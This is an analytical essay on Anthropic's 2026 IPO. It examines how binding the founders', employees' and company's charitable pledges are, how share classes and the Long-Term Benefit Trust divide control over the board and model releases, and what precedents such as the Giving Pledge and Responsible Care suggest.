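It is less clear what the 80% is a percentage of. Fortune describes it as a share of the founders' wealth, and KSL as a share of their equity. The difference began to matter in April, when Anthropic arranged a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders. The sellers included Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. A pledge of wealth would cover the cash from that sale, but a pledge of equity might not. The sale didn't break the pledge on either reading, since the founders may keep a fifth of what they own. But the pledge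 has no announced deadline or recipients, so it is hard to say what would break it, other than a founder dying and leaving their fortune to their children.

The prospectus reportedly describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. Courts would probably treat them that way regardless of the prospectus, because the founders told the public what they intended to do and received nothing in return. Unless a founder has privately signed a pledge to a particular charity, no charity has a promise to enforce, even under section 90.

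A founder who backs out therefore loses only reputation. The IPO has at least made founders' conduct easier to follow. Directors and senior officers of a listed American company must report their sales and gifts of its shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), normally within two business days. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so outsiders will be able to compare what each sells with what each gives away. Founders without such posts may not have to report.

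There is little giving to observe so far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, according to KSL. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Even a willing donor may be slow. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, said that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step". Without a deadline, outsiders can't tell whether a founder who gives nothing in the first year is breaking his word or looking for good projects.

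### Employees' shares and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*. The company gives three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share a newer employee donates. Protos reports that the one-for-one rate applies to employees whose offer letters are dated 17 May 2024 or later.

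UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises estimates by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that Anthropic employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add about $53 billion. The company would then give about $2.30 for each dollar from employees, which suggests that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher matching rate.

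Some of these gifts go through donor-advised funds (DAFs), which are accounts held at a charity. Anthropic works with DAF providers such as Daffy. The gift is legally complete when the shares enter the account. The charity that runs the account then owns them, and the donor can't take them back. The donor can claim a tax deduction straight away and advise later on which charities should receive the money, and the charity running the account usually follows that advice. But federal law sets no deadline for paying the money out. An employee could keep a promise to give by putting $1 million into a DAF today, even if the money then stayed there for twenty years before reaching the charities they had in mind. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects young AI workers to give quickly, though he has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

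Accounts of the programme disagree about whether employees' pledges are binding. Anthropic's figures suggest that most of the pledged shares are not yet in donor-advised funds (DAFs), although those who consider the pledges binding tend to assume that they are. UA.News reports that the company had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September. Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match the shares that employees donated in August, and that it settled this in October with about 28 million shares, or about 5% of the number in reserve. The company would have no reason to reserve shares for gifts it had already matched, so most of the reserve appears to be for donations that employees have yet to make.

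The timing of the expense also suggests that Anthropic owes the match only after an employee donates. Under American accounting rules, a company records an unconditional promise to give when it makes the promise, and a conditional one when the condition is met. Anthropic recorded this expense in the quarter when employees donated.

Employees can't take back shares they have donated, but they probably can withdraw shares they have only pledged. In August, employees gave between about 9 million and 28 million of their own shares, depending on the mix of matching rates. The $23 billion in pledges represents about 240 million shares at the price of about $95 that UA.News uses. UA.News says the final sum will depend on whether employees fulfil their commitments. Being in the matching programme does not by itself prevent an employee from withdrawing, but he might be unable to if he has signed a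 pledge to a particular charity in a state that enforces such pledges.

Withdrawing a pledge has consequences, mostly for the charities. At $83 a share, an employee who has pledged 1,000 shares at the three-to-one rate could keep $83,000 before tax by backing out, but his chosen charities would lose $332,000. An employee who cares about those charities at all has a strong reason to go ahead with the donation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a special class of employee votes is almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged, so an employee who withdraws might also lose influence.

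Anthropic's promise to match employees' donations is firmer than the founders' pledges. Under the matching plan, the company "will donate" a share for each share an employee donates. People who took a job at Anthropic partly because of that term gave their work in return, which is the consideration that an ordinary charitable pledge lacks. If Anthropic refused to match an employee's donation, the employee would have a much better case than a charity that was relying on the founders' pledges.

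Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports, so a lack of donations before then would not be evidence of bad faith. A company can also delay employees who want to donate. OpenAI let its staff donate shares in November 2025 after a delay of about 18 months, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

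### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. After the IPO, UA.News reported that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic therefore still controls the shares it puts into the fund, whereas founders and employees who give shares to a charity no longer own them. The sole owner of an LLC can normally rewrite its rules, or close it down and take back the assets, unless the owner has agreed to restrictions. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's structure and governance, and those documents could contain such restrictions. The OpenAI Foundation, by comparison, is a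 nonprofit that directly holds a 26% stake in OpenAI.

The tax rules reflect the same difference. Anthropic can claim a deduction only when it moves shares from the fund to a public charity, not when it puts them into the fund, according to another Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News. Brian Mittendorf, chair of the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the AP that the announcement shows "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now".

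A private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its assets each year and file public tax returns, but an LLC does not have to do either. For a fund of $80 billion, the 5% minimum would be about $4 billion a year. Anthropic has said that it will report on the fund's activities and that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. It has also committed $200 million, or 0.25% of the fund's estimated value, to studying AI's effects on the economy. UA.News describes this as the fund's first announced commitment.

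Anthropic chose an LLC for flexibility. It says the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", such as workers who lose out because of AI. It argues that "given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed". Mittendorf points out that an LLC can make payouts to individuals that a charity could not, and other technology donors, including Mark Zuckerberg, have also chosen LLCs. But the need for flexibility doesn't explain why nobody outside the company can insist that the fund pay anyone. Anthropic could have kept that flexibility and still bound itself to spend the money, for instance by writing a minimum annual payout into the LLC's rules and giving an outside body a veto over changing it.

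Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, describes the trade-off of using an LLC: "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accuses Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while it keeps control and resists disclosure. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment at a time when, he said, some billionaires play down the importance of giving, but he would not get too excited before seeing some evidence of what is happening. He recommended that the fund support effective nonprofits that already exist, and warned against the arrogance of technology donors who assume their professional expertise makes them wise philanthropists.

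Buchanan's position fits the facts best. Marcus may be right about the company's motives, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have made the same announcement as one that hadn't yet worked out the details. It will be easier to tell which kind of company this is once the fund publishes its rules and a year of spending.

Even then, it is hard to see who would enforce the promise. Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, said the announcement helps investors to "know what they're buying". Investors can sue a company that misleads them, but they would gain if Anthropic broke this promise. If it cancelled the fund's shares instead of giving them away, every other share's claim on the company would grow by about 5%. The workers whom the fund might help would lose out, and they have no contract with Anthropic.

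UA.News reports that the fund's stake may also rise by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation climbs by more than 50% compared with the IPO price, with the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. Two percentage points is about 340 million shares, worth roughly $42 billion at that price. The word "may" leaves unclear whether the company must add those shares or merely can, which is an important difference. Either way, the trigger is the company's market value, so an executive who cares about the fund's causes would have one more reason to want the share price to rise, but no additional reason to test a model properly. Anthropic could instead have tied the extra shares to something like a clean report from outside evaluators.

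### How the instruments compare

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have already moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Their spokesperson told The New York Times that they did so last year to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL. The couple no longer own the shares, but they haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't trace the money.

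Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it in 2024. Signatories promise to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills, and the organisers call this a moral commitment, not a legal contract. Musk later criticised Anthropic's fund and recommended that the company give shares directly to the public. He then made a more precise promise, to give each child in the United States a SpaceX share from his own holding during 2027. The New Indian Express values these shares at roughly $10.5 billion in total.

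The table ranks these instruments by how hard it would be for the promiser to escape, using the first four of the five tests.

| Instrument | Specific? | Would outsiders see a breach? | Who can change it? | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer | Yes | Not applicable, since the gift is complete | Neither donor can reverse it | They can't back out |
| 2. Employees' donated shares | Yes | Not applicable, though money may sit in a DAF | No donor can reverse it | They can't back out |
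| 3. Anthropic's match | Yes, at fixed ratios | Employees would | Anthropic, probably only for future donations | Lawsuits and angry staff |
| 4. Employees' unfulfilled pledges | Yes, once an employee names an amount | The company would, the public mostly not | Each employee, in most cases | Losing the match and perhaps some votes |
| 5. Musk's SpaceX shares | Yes, with a date | Yes | Musk | Reputation |
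| 6. Public Benefit Fund | Its size is, its spending isn't | Only partly | Anthropic | Reputation |
| 7. The co-founders' 80% | Only the percentage | Partly, through SEC reports | Each founder | Reputation |
| 8. Giving Pledge signatures | Barely | Rarely before the signatory dies | Each signatory | Reputation |

Some of these rankings are debatable. Musk's promise ranks above the fund because anyone will be able to check by the end of 2027 whether children have received the shares. But Anthropic has at least set its shares aside, and a reader who values that more than a deadline could reasonably swap the two.

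The ranking also helps in judging Anthropic's claim that about a fifth of its shares will go to the public good. Protos puts the total at 16.9 billion shares. Based on that total, the founders' pledge covers about 8% of the company, the fund 5%, the reserved matching shares a little over 3% and employees' own pledges between 1% and 2%. These add up to nearly 18%, and shares that employees have already donated may explain some of the gap. Almost three-quarters of the 18% comes from the founders' pledge and the fund, Anthropic's two weakest instruments in the table.

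The remaining test is whether the promised act bears on safe conduct, and none of the eight passes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Wolfolds says nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is", so more of them may take up such work. The research could make AI safer in general, but a grant to an outside laboratory doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay a model.

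## Who controls Anthropic: the trust, the founders' share and employee votes

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. The other four let the company assign votes regardless of how much stock each holder owns. Dario Amodei held only about 2% of Anthropic in August, according to The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*, too little to win a stockholder vote by himself. The table is based on descriptions of the prospectus in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and by thezvi.

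| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Electing and removing "Class T" directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
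| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Almost nothing | Yes |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The number of votes attached to the Class F share varies. If the Class A holders have A votes between them, the Class F share has

F = (0.501/0.499) × A ≈ 1.004A

If Class A stock carried 10 billion votes, the founders would have about 10.04 billion. Their number of votes rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, so raising money never dilutes their control.

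Founder LLC's members are the seven co-founders. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, though some decisions need a larger majority. Four founders can therefore outvote the other three and every public shareholder combined. If the founders can't reach a majority, for instance because six remain and split evenly, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A holders' votes. Public shareholders could win a general vote without the founders' support only in that case.

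The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. These make up about a tenth of all Anthropic's shares, so seven founders voting together would have at least about 55% of the general vote.

Class E shares carry the employee votes. These depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged nothing has almost no votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. They expire when the Class F share does.

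### Who chooses the seven directors

Accounts of the prospectus agree that Class T directors fill a majority of the board's seats, but differ on how freely the trustees can choose them. The September draft gave the trust four of the seven directors, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Class A and Class F holders would elect the other three: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and someone the company had not yet named.

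An Associated Press report, which Boston 25 News published shortly before the IPO, describes a more complicated arrangement. The trust elects three directors and the stockholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director can take or lose the seat. The AP says the founders will probably control that committee.

The two reports are consistent if the seventh director is formally a Class T director whom the trustees can't choose alone. thezvi's summary supports this reading, since it describes a trust majority but calls one of the seats "trickier". On this reading, the trustees in practice choose three directors, the founders choose three, and both must approve the seventh.

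The founders can sit on the nominating committee because of the trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic such a company, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The committee can in practice deny the trust a board majority, even though the exemption depends on the trust's power to elect one.

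The trust had already lost its board majority before the IPO because one of its seats was vacant. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the evidence, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority. By 7 October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post (loops, 2026). The trust's three sitting directors were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected, and the chief executive could break a tie.

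### When the trustees want to stop a release

Imagine that Anthropic has finished a model that would earn $10 billion a year. Some tests suggest that it could help an attacker shut down a power grid, and others don't. The founders want to release it now with extra safeguards, while the trustees want to wait six months for better tests.

The trustees have no vote on the model's release. Stockholders don't normally vote on products, and the Class T share carries no vote on general matters. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust counsels Anthropic's leaders on major decisions involving AI risks, so the trustees can offer advice. But the executives can release the model against that advice.

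The trustees exercise their power mainly through the board, which can overrule or replace the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss him themselves. If each director sides with the people who chose them, the seventh director's vote decides the result.

| Seventh director | Votes to wait | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust | 4 | 3 | The board can order a delay |
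| Sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Depends on who needs a majority |

If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can release a model unless the board stops him, a tied board vote lets him proceed. If the company's rules instead required board approval, a tie would block the release, giving the trust's three directors a veto. Anthropic could create this strong safeguard without changing any share class, but it would work only if Amodei lost the casting vote he held before the IPO.

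The directors might not vote as the table assumes. Directors owe duties to the company, not to the trustees, so a director the trust appointed could look at the tests and honestly favour release. The trustees could then replace any of the three directors they elect directly, though perhaps not before the launch. They couldn't replace the seventh director without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the AP that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

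The founders are similarly limited, because Delaware law generally lets only the class of stock that elected a director remove that director without cause. The founders therefore can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's three directors. Each side can protect its own directors, and both would put pressure on the seventh.

If the trust won that director over and the board dismissed Dario Amodei over a disagreement, he might keep his vote in Founder LLC, and the founders could go on electing him to the board. The Straits Times reports that a founder can lose his place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", which might not cover a disagreement. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back five days later. But boards usually appoint their own committees, so Anthropic's new majority of four directors could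 also try to take over the nominating committee, unless the company's charter prevents it.

### Who can change or end the trust

In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper comparing the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the paper, Anthropic's structure is the better model, but a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust arrangement.

loops looked for that power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out the rights of each class of shares, and didn't find it in the version in force in early October. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concludes that any mechanism for dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. If so, an outsider can read the rules for electing the directors but not the rules for abolishing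 the body that elects most of them.

loops also expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the IPO. Libnanews reports that under the final prospectus the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, but doesn't list them. Anthropic has planned for the share's disappearance, according to KSL, and for the possibility that someone with no duty to its mission gets hold of it. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The filing explains that Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is a reasonable aim, but the same flexibility would be useful to anyone who wanted to escape the trust.

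The Class F share may also have changed who can reach a supermajority. Suppose, for illustration, that ending the trust takes two-thirds of the general vote and that the Class F share counts towards it. Outside investors, with at most 49.9%, couldn't end the trust over the founders' objection. The founders would need 16.6 percentage points on top of their 50.1%, which is a third of the Class A votes, and their own Class A shares could supply about 5 of those points. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. On these assumptions, the Class F share protects the trust from investors but makes it more dependent on the founders.

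Zvi Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is misleading as a description of the dispute over the model, because employees have no reported vote on releases or on who sits on the board. With the seventh director's support, the founders can also win that dispute without the employees.

Mowshowitz's claim is more plausible if it means that founders and employees can change the trust's powers, since tie-breaking votes on special matters would suit that kind of decision. But the October certificate required the trustees' consent to convert their share, and a group that needs the trustees' consent can't overrule them. Anthropic may have dropped that requirement for the IPO or put a way around it in the trust agreement. The claim is therefore possible but unproven. Settling it would require the list of matters on which Class E holders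 vote and the majority needed for each.

If employees have a decisive vote on the trust, their independence matters too. The largest pledgers have the most votes, and some of them probably joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they also work for the founders, and a higher share price gives them more money to donate. OpenAI staff, many of whom held valuable equity, joined the campaign to bring Altman back in 2023, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts.

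### The case for shutting investors out

Anthropic's outside lawyers explained the trust's original design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and the lawyers presented the trust as a way to use corporate governance to help AI develop safely. It was set up as a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of enriching named beneficiaries, and it received advance notice of certain key board actions. Anthropic said that the five trustees would choose a growing portion of the board.

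The trust began with one of five board seats and was due to reach three. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent a weekend telling investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. A spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said that "stability is a key", but thought that a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen there. That is possible because directors can dismiss a chief executive even if the trustees who elected them can't.

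The best argument for the present structure is that without it, investors could force a careful company to hurry. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk unfit to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because his price was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests, but shareholders might still replace them for doing so, which Anthropic's public shareholders can't do.

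Investors may well want to replace the directors. Anthropic has made roughly $500 billion of computing commitments that it can't cancel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. If growth slows, it will still owe that money, and holding back a finished model will look very expensive. Anthropic states in its filing that it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety priorities. An investor who wanted those products can sell their shares but can't elect directors who would develop them.

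Anthropic said in its prospectus that its governance structure would make unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts to remove directors more difficult, according to UA.News. The trust could provide part of this protection alone, since a merger needs the board's approval. The Class F share adds protection in general stockholder votes and secures the other three board seats. Without it, the founders would easily lose those votes because they own so little of the company. The share also spreads control among seven people, whereas Mark Zuckerberg alone has about 60% of the votes at Meta.

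### What restrains the founders

Shutting investors out doesn't remove the founders' own reasons to hurry, whether money, ambition or fear of a more reckless rival. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Founders who believe this have a reason to speed up even without pressure from shareholders.

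The founders' good intentions don't fully resolve concerns about their control. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the AP that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" really think their work is good for humanity but may not ask the right questions about how to measure that good. In the power-grid example, both sides could claim to be serving Anthropic's purpose, and the 50.1% vote does not favour the side with the better evidence. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, calls the founders' control "impregnable" by design. He finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and the trustees' board majority tried to correct it.

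The founders' control could last a long time, because it starts to lapse only when fewer than three eligible founders remain. The Straits Times says successors also count towards the three. If Founder LLC had three members left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Libnanews says a shortage of founders must last 90 days, and another 450 days must then pass, before Anthropic takes back the share, or about 18 months in total. Hiltzik, writing about an earlier version of the prospectus, puts the delay at about three years. After that, the trust would keep its Class T share, if that share still existed, and Class A holders would elect the other directors.

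One rule could conflict with the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth. Each founder must keep a minimum number of shares to count towards the three, according to Business Standard. If donated shares reduce that holding, a founder who gives quickly could lose their vote sooner than one who delays. Anthropic could avoid this by setting the minimum below a fifth of each founder's present stake, or by ignoring gifts to charity when it calculates their holdings.

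The trust can still make a reckless decision more embarrassing. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell, both trust appointees, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which should help them learn about a dangerous release before the public does. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose, normally within four business days, that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its operations. A resignation just before a launch would alarm customers and regulators even if it changed no votes. Gadinis thinks the pressure on a public company to explain itself could matter as much as the formal structure.

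That depends on the trustees' willingness to oppose the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The founders can't simply dismiss them, but trustees who choose their successors may come to prefer agreeable colleagues. Turnover has been quick. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026 and had left by October, when UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* listed four trustees and one remaining vacancy. Stubbs serves with former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and global health leader Neil Buddy Shah.

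None of the four came from AI safety research. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke and Fontaine may be excellent at judging whether an executive is hiding something, but in a dispute over test results they would need help from technical experts who don't report to the founders.

The trust's known uses of its power are all appointments, such as that of Narasimhan to the board, which Anthropic announced. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release. They may have changed decisions through private advice, which outsiders wouldn't see. They have also had little time to use a board majority, since they gained one only in April 2026 and a vacancy had reduced it to a tie by early October.

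## How similar pledges fared elsewhere

Nobody will know for years whether Anthropic's founders have kept their 80% pledge, but other rich people and companies made comparable promises long ago. The base rate, or how often such promises are kept, is a sensible place to start before considering what is unusual about AI.

### Billionaires who promised half

The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) estimated how many had given that much. They wrote for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, and use the results to argue for taxing large fortunes.

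Signatories who have died are the fairest test, because living ones can still leave their money to charity in a will. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, counting each couple as one, eight (36%) had given away at least half their wealth. The average share given away was 43%. Only Chuck Feeney, who co-founded Duty Free Shoppers, gave away his entire fortune, which was $8 billion.

With only 22 cases, the rate is uncertain. If they were a random sample of signatories, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 20% to 57%. Some estates are also unsettled. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018 worth $20 billion after giving away $2 billion, and it may be years before anyone knows how much more his estate will give. Some of the figures are inconsistent. Collins and colleagues count 13 of the dead as having given less than half, which leaves one of the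 22 unaccounted for. They put the combined wealth of all 22 at $43.4 billion, less than the $59 billion they give for the 14 who signed in 2010.

The living signatories are much further behind. Of the 57 American signatories from 2010, 43 were still alive and 32 of those were still billionaires. Those 32 had given away about 18% of their combined wealth, and only Laura and John Arnold had passed half. Their combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. Collins and colleagues call the 283% almost 19% a year, but they seem to have divided the total by 15 years, and the compound rate is about 9%. The growth figures also leave out the 11 living signatories who are no longer billionaires, seven of them largely because they gave so much away, so they exaggerate how much the wealth of the signatories as a whole has outgrown their giving.

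Even steady giving can leave a donor richer. If he gives away a fraction g of his shares each year while their price rises at a rate r, his remaining fortune grows whenever

(1 + r)(1 − g) > 1

A donor who gives away 5% of their remaining shares each year will still see the value of their holding grow if the share price rises by more than about 5.3% a year. In 2006 Buffett set aside shares worth $36 billion, 83% of his wealth at the time, and began giving the Gates Foundation 5% of the remaining block each year. He was worth $162 billion in 2025.

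This growth also distorts the scores. Collins and colleagues divide what a person has given by the sum of those gifts and the person's present wealth. A founder who gives away half of his shares at $10 and keeps the rest until they reach $100 therefore scores 10/(10 + 100), or 9%. A donor whose fortune collapses scores too high. The oilman T. Boone Pickens gave away about $1 billion and died worth $500 million, which scores 67%, but he had been worth $4 billion at his peak. Anthropic's share price could rise or fall a lot, so anyone tracking its founders' giving should measure it in shares as well as dollars.

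Much of the money in these totals has gone to foundations rather than directly to working charities. The 2010 signatories had given an estimated $206 billion, 80% of it to private foundations. Barron Hilton, the hotel heir, kept his pledge by giving 77% of his wealth, mostly to a foundation that his father had set up. In 2023 that foundation held $7.1 billion and made $280 million in grants, about 4% of its assets. That rate was unusually low, as the foundations of living 2010 signatories paid out a median of 9.2% that year, well above the 5% legal minimum.

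The pledge's organisers don't claim to police it and have said they don't track who has given what, so there is no official count to compare with these estimates. The true totals are probably higher, since outsiders can't always see donations made through DAFs and LLCs, and some donors prefer to give quietly. Collins, one of the pledge's critics, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) that the findings don't mean the effort should shut down.

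### Pledges that fall due sooner

If a billionaire's pledge allows giving at death, it may take decades to find out whether it was kept. Giving What We Can, an organisation linked to effective altruism, asks people to give at least 10% of their income every year for life, so a pledger can break the commitment within a year. According to its *2025 Impact evaluation*, roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record over $80 million of donations a year.

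Many similar pledges lapse. In a 2018 survey of the effective altruism movement, about 40% of respondents who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge reported donating too little to keep it. Giving What We Can's evaluation for 2020–2022 found that the average pledger's donations stayed level or rose over the years, but its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* used new data and a different method and found a decline. Giving What We Can attributed this mainly to fewer pledgers continuing to record significant donations, and found that those who did continue gave about as much as before.

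Some people who stop recording donations may still be making them, but the pattern suggests that pledgers tend to stop giving altogether rather than gradually give less. An annual deadline lets a friend or charity notice this early, while they can still do something about it.

Members of Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, make a legally binding promise to donate a chosen share of what they personally receive when they sell their company. This suits people whose wealth is all in one company, because they don't owe the donation until the sale gives them cash. But comparing the sums pledged with the sums paid wouldn't show how many members keep their word, because most start-ups never make their founders rich, and members who receive nothing owe nothing. The promise also does little to bind a founder who keeps the shares for life.

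### Would they have given anyway?

People who sign a pledge may differ from those who don't, a problem statisticians call selection. Imagine 100 billionaires, 40 of whom have always meant to give away half their wealth. Thirty of those 40 sign a pledge, along with 20 others who mainly want the publicity. Although the pledge changes nobody's mind, 30 of the 50 signatories (60%) give away half, compared with 10 of the 50 non-signatories (20%), so signing appears to have tripled the rate.

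Some generous people don't sign giving pledges. George Soros never joined the Giving Pledge, but Forbes estimates that he has given away 76% of his wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Forbes' estimate for Warren Buffett is 30%, though Buffett has given more in dollars.

Sometimes a pledger's charitable bequest plainly depends far more on tax law than on the pledge. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his fortune in aviation safety, signed the Giving Pledge a month before he died in 2012. Collins and colleagues report that his will would have left nothing to charity if there had been no estate tax when he died. The tax was in force, and he gave about $400 million in total through lifetime gifts and his estate.

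If people who pledge already wanted to give, it is hard to tell whether the pledge restrains them. Anthropic's founders volunteered an unusually high percentage, so they probably wanted to give already. This selection effect matters less to a charity planning its budget, which only needs to know whether the money will come.

### A code of conduct for chemical companies

Economists have had better data on which companies promise to behave well, because American factories must report their toxic emissions by law. The best-studied promise is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

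Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes didn't say how far emissions should fall. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in a report that its chief executive signed. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers also write and largely assess their own safety frameworks.

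King and Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and tracked how far its actual emissions were from that prediction. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, the opposite of the selection in the billionaire example. In the simpler models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign that membership helped.

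Meanwhile, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could have advertised a large, real reduction in pollution that the programme did not cause. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) partly explains why companies are tempted to leave the effort to others. When self-regulation fails, it often harms the whole industry, not just the companies that made no effort.

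Later researchers tried to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied emissions, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied accidents. From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether this reduced emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether it reduced accidents.

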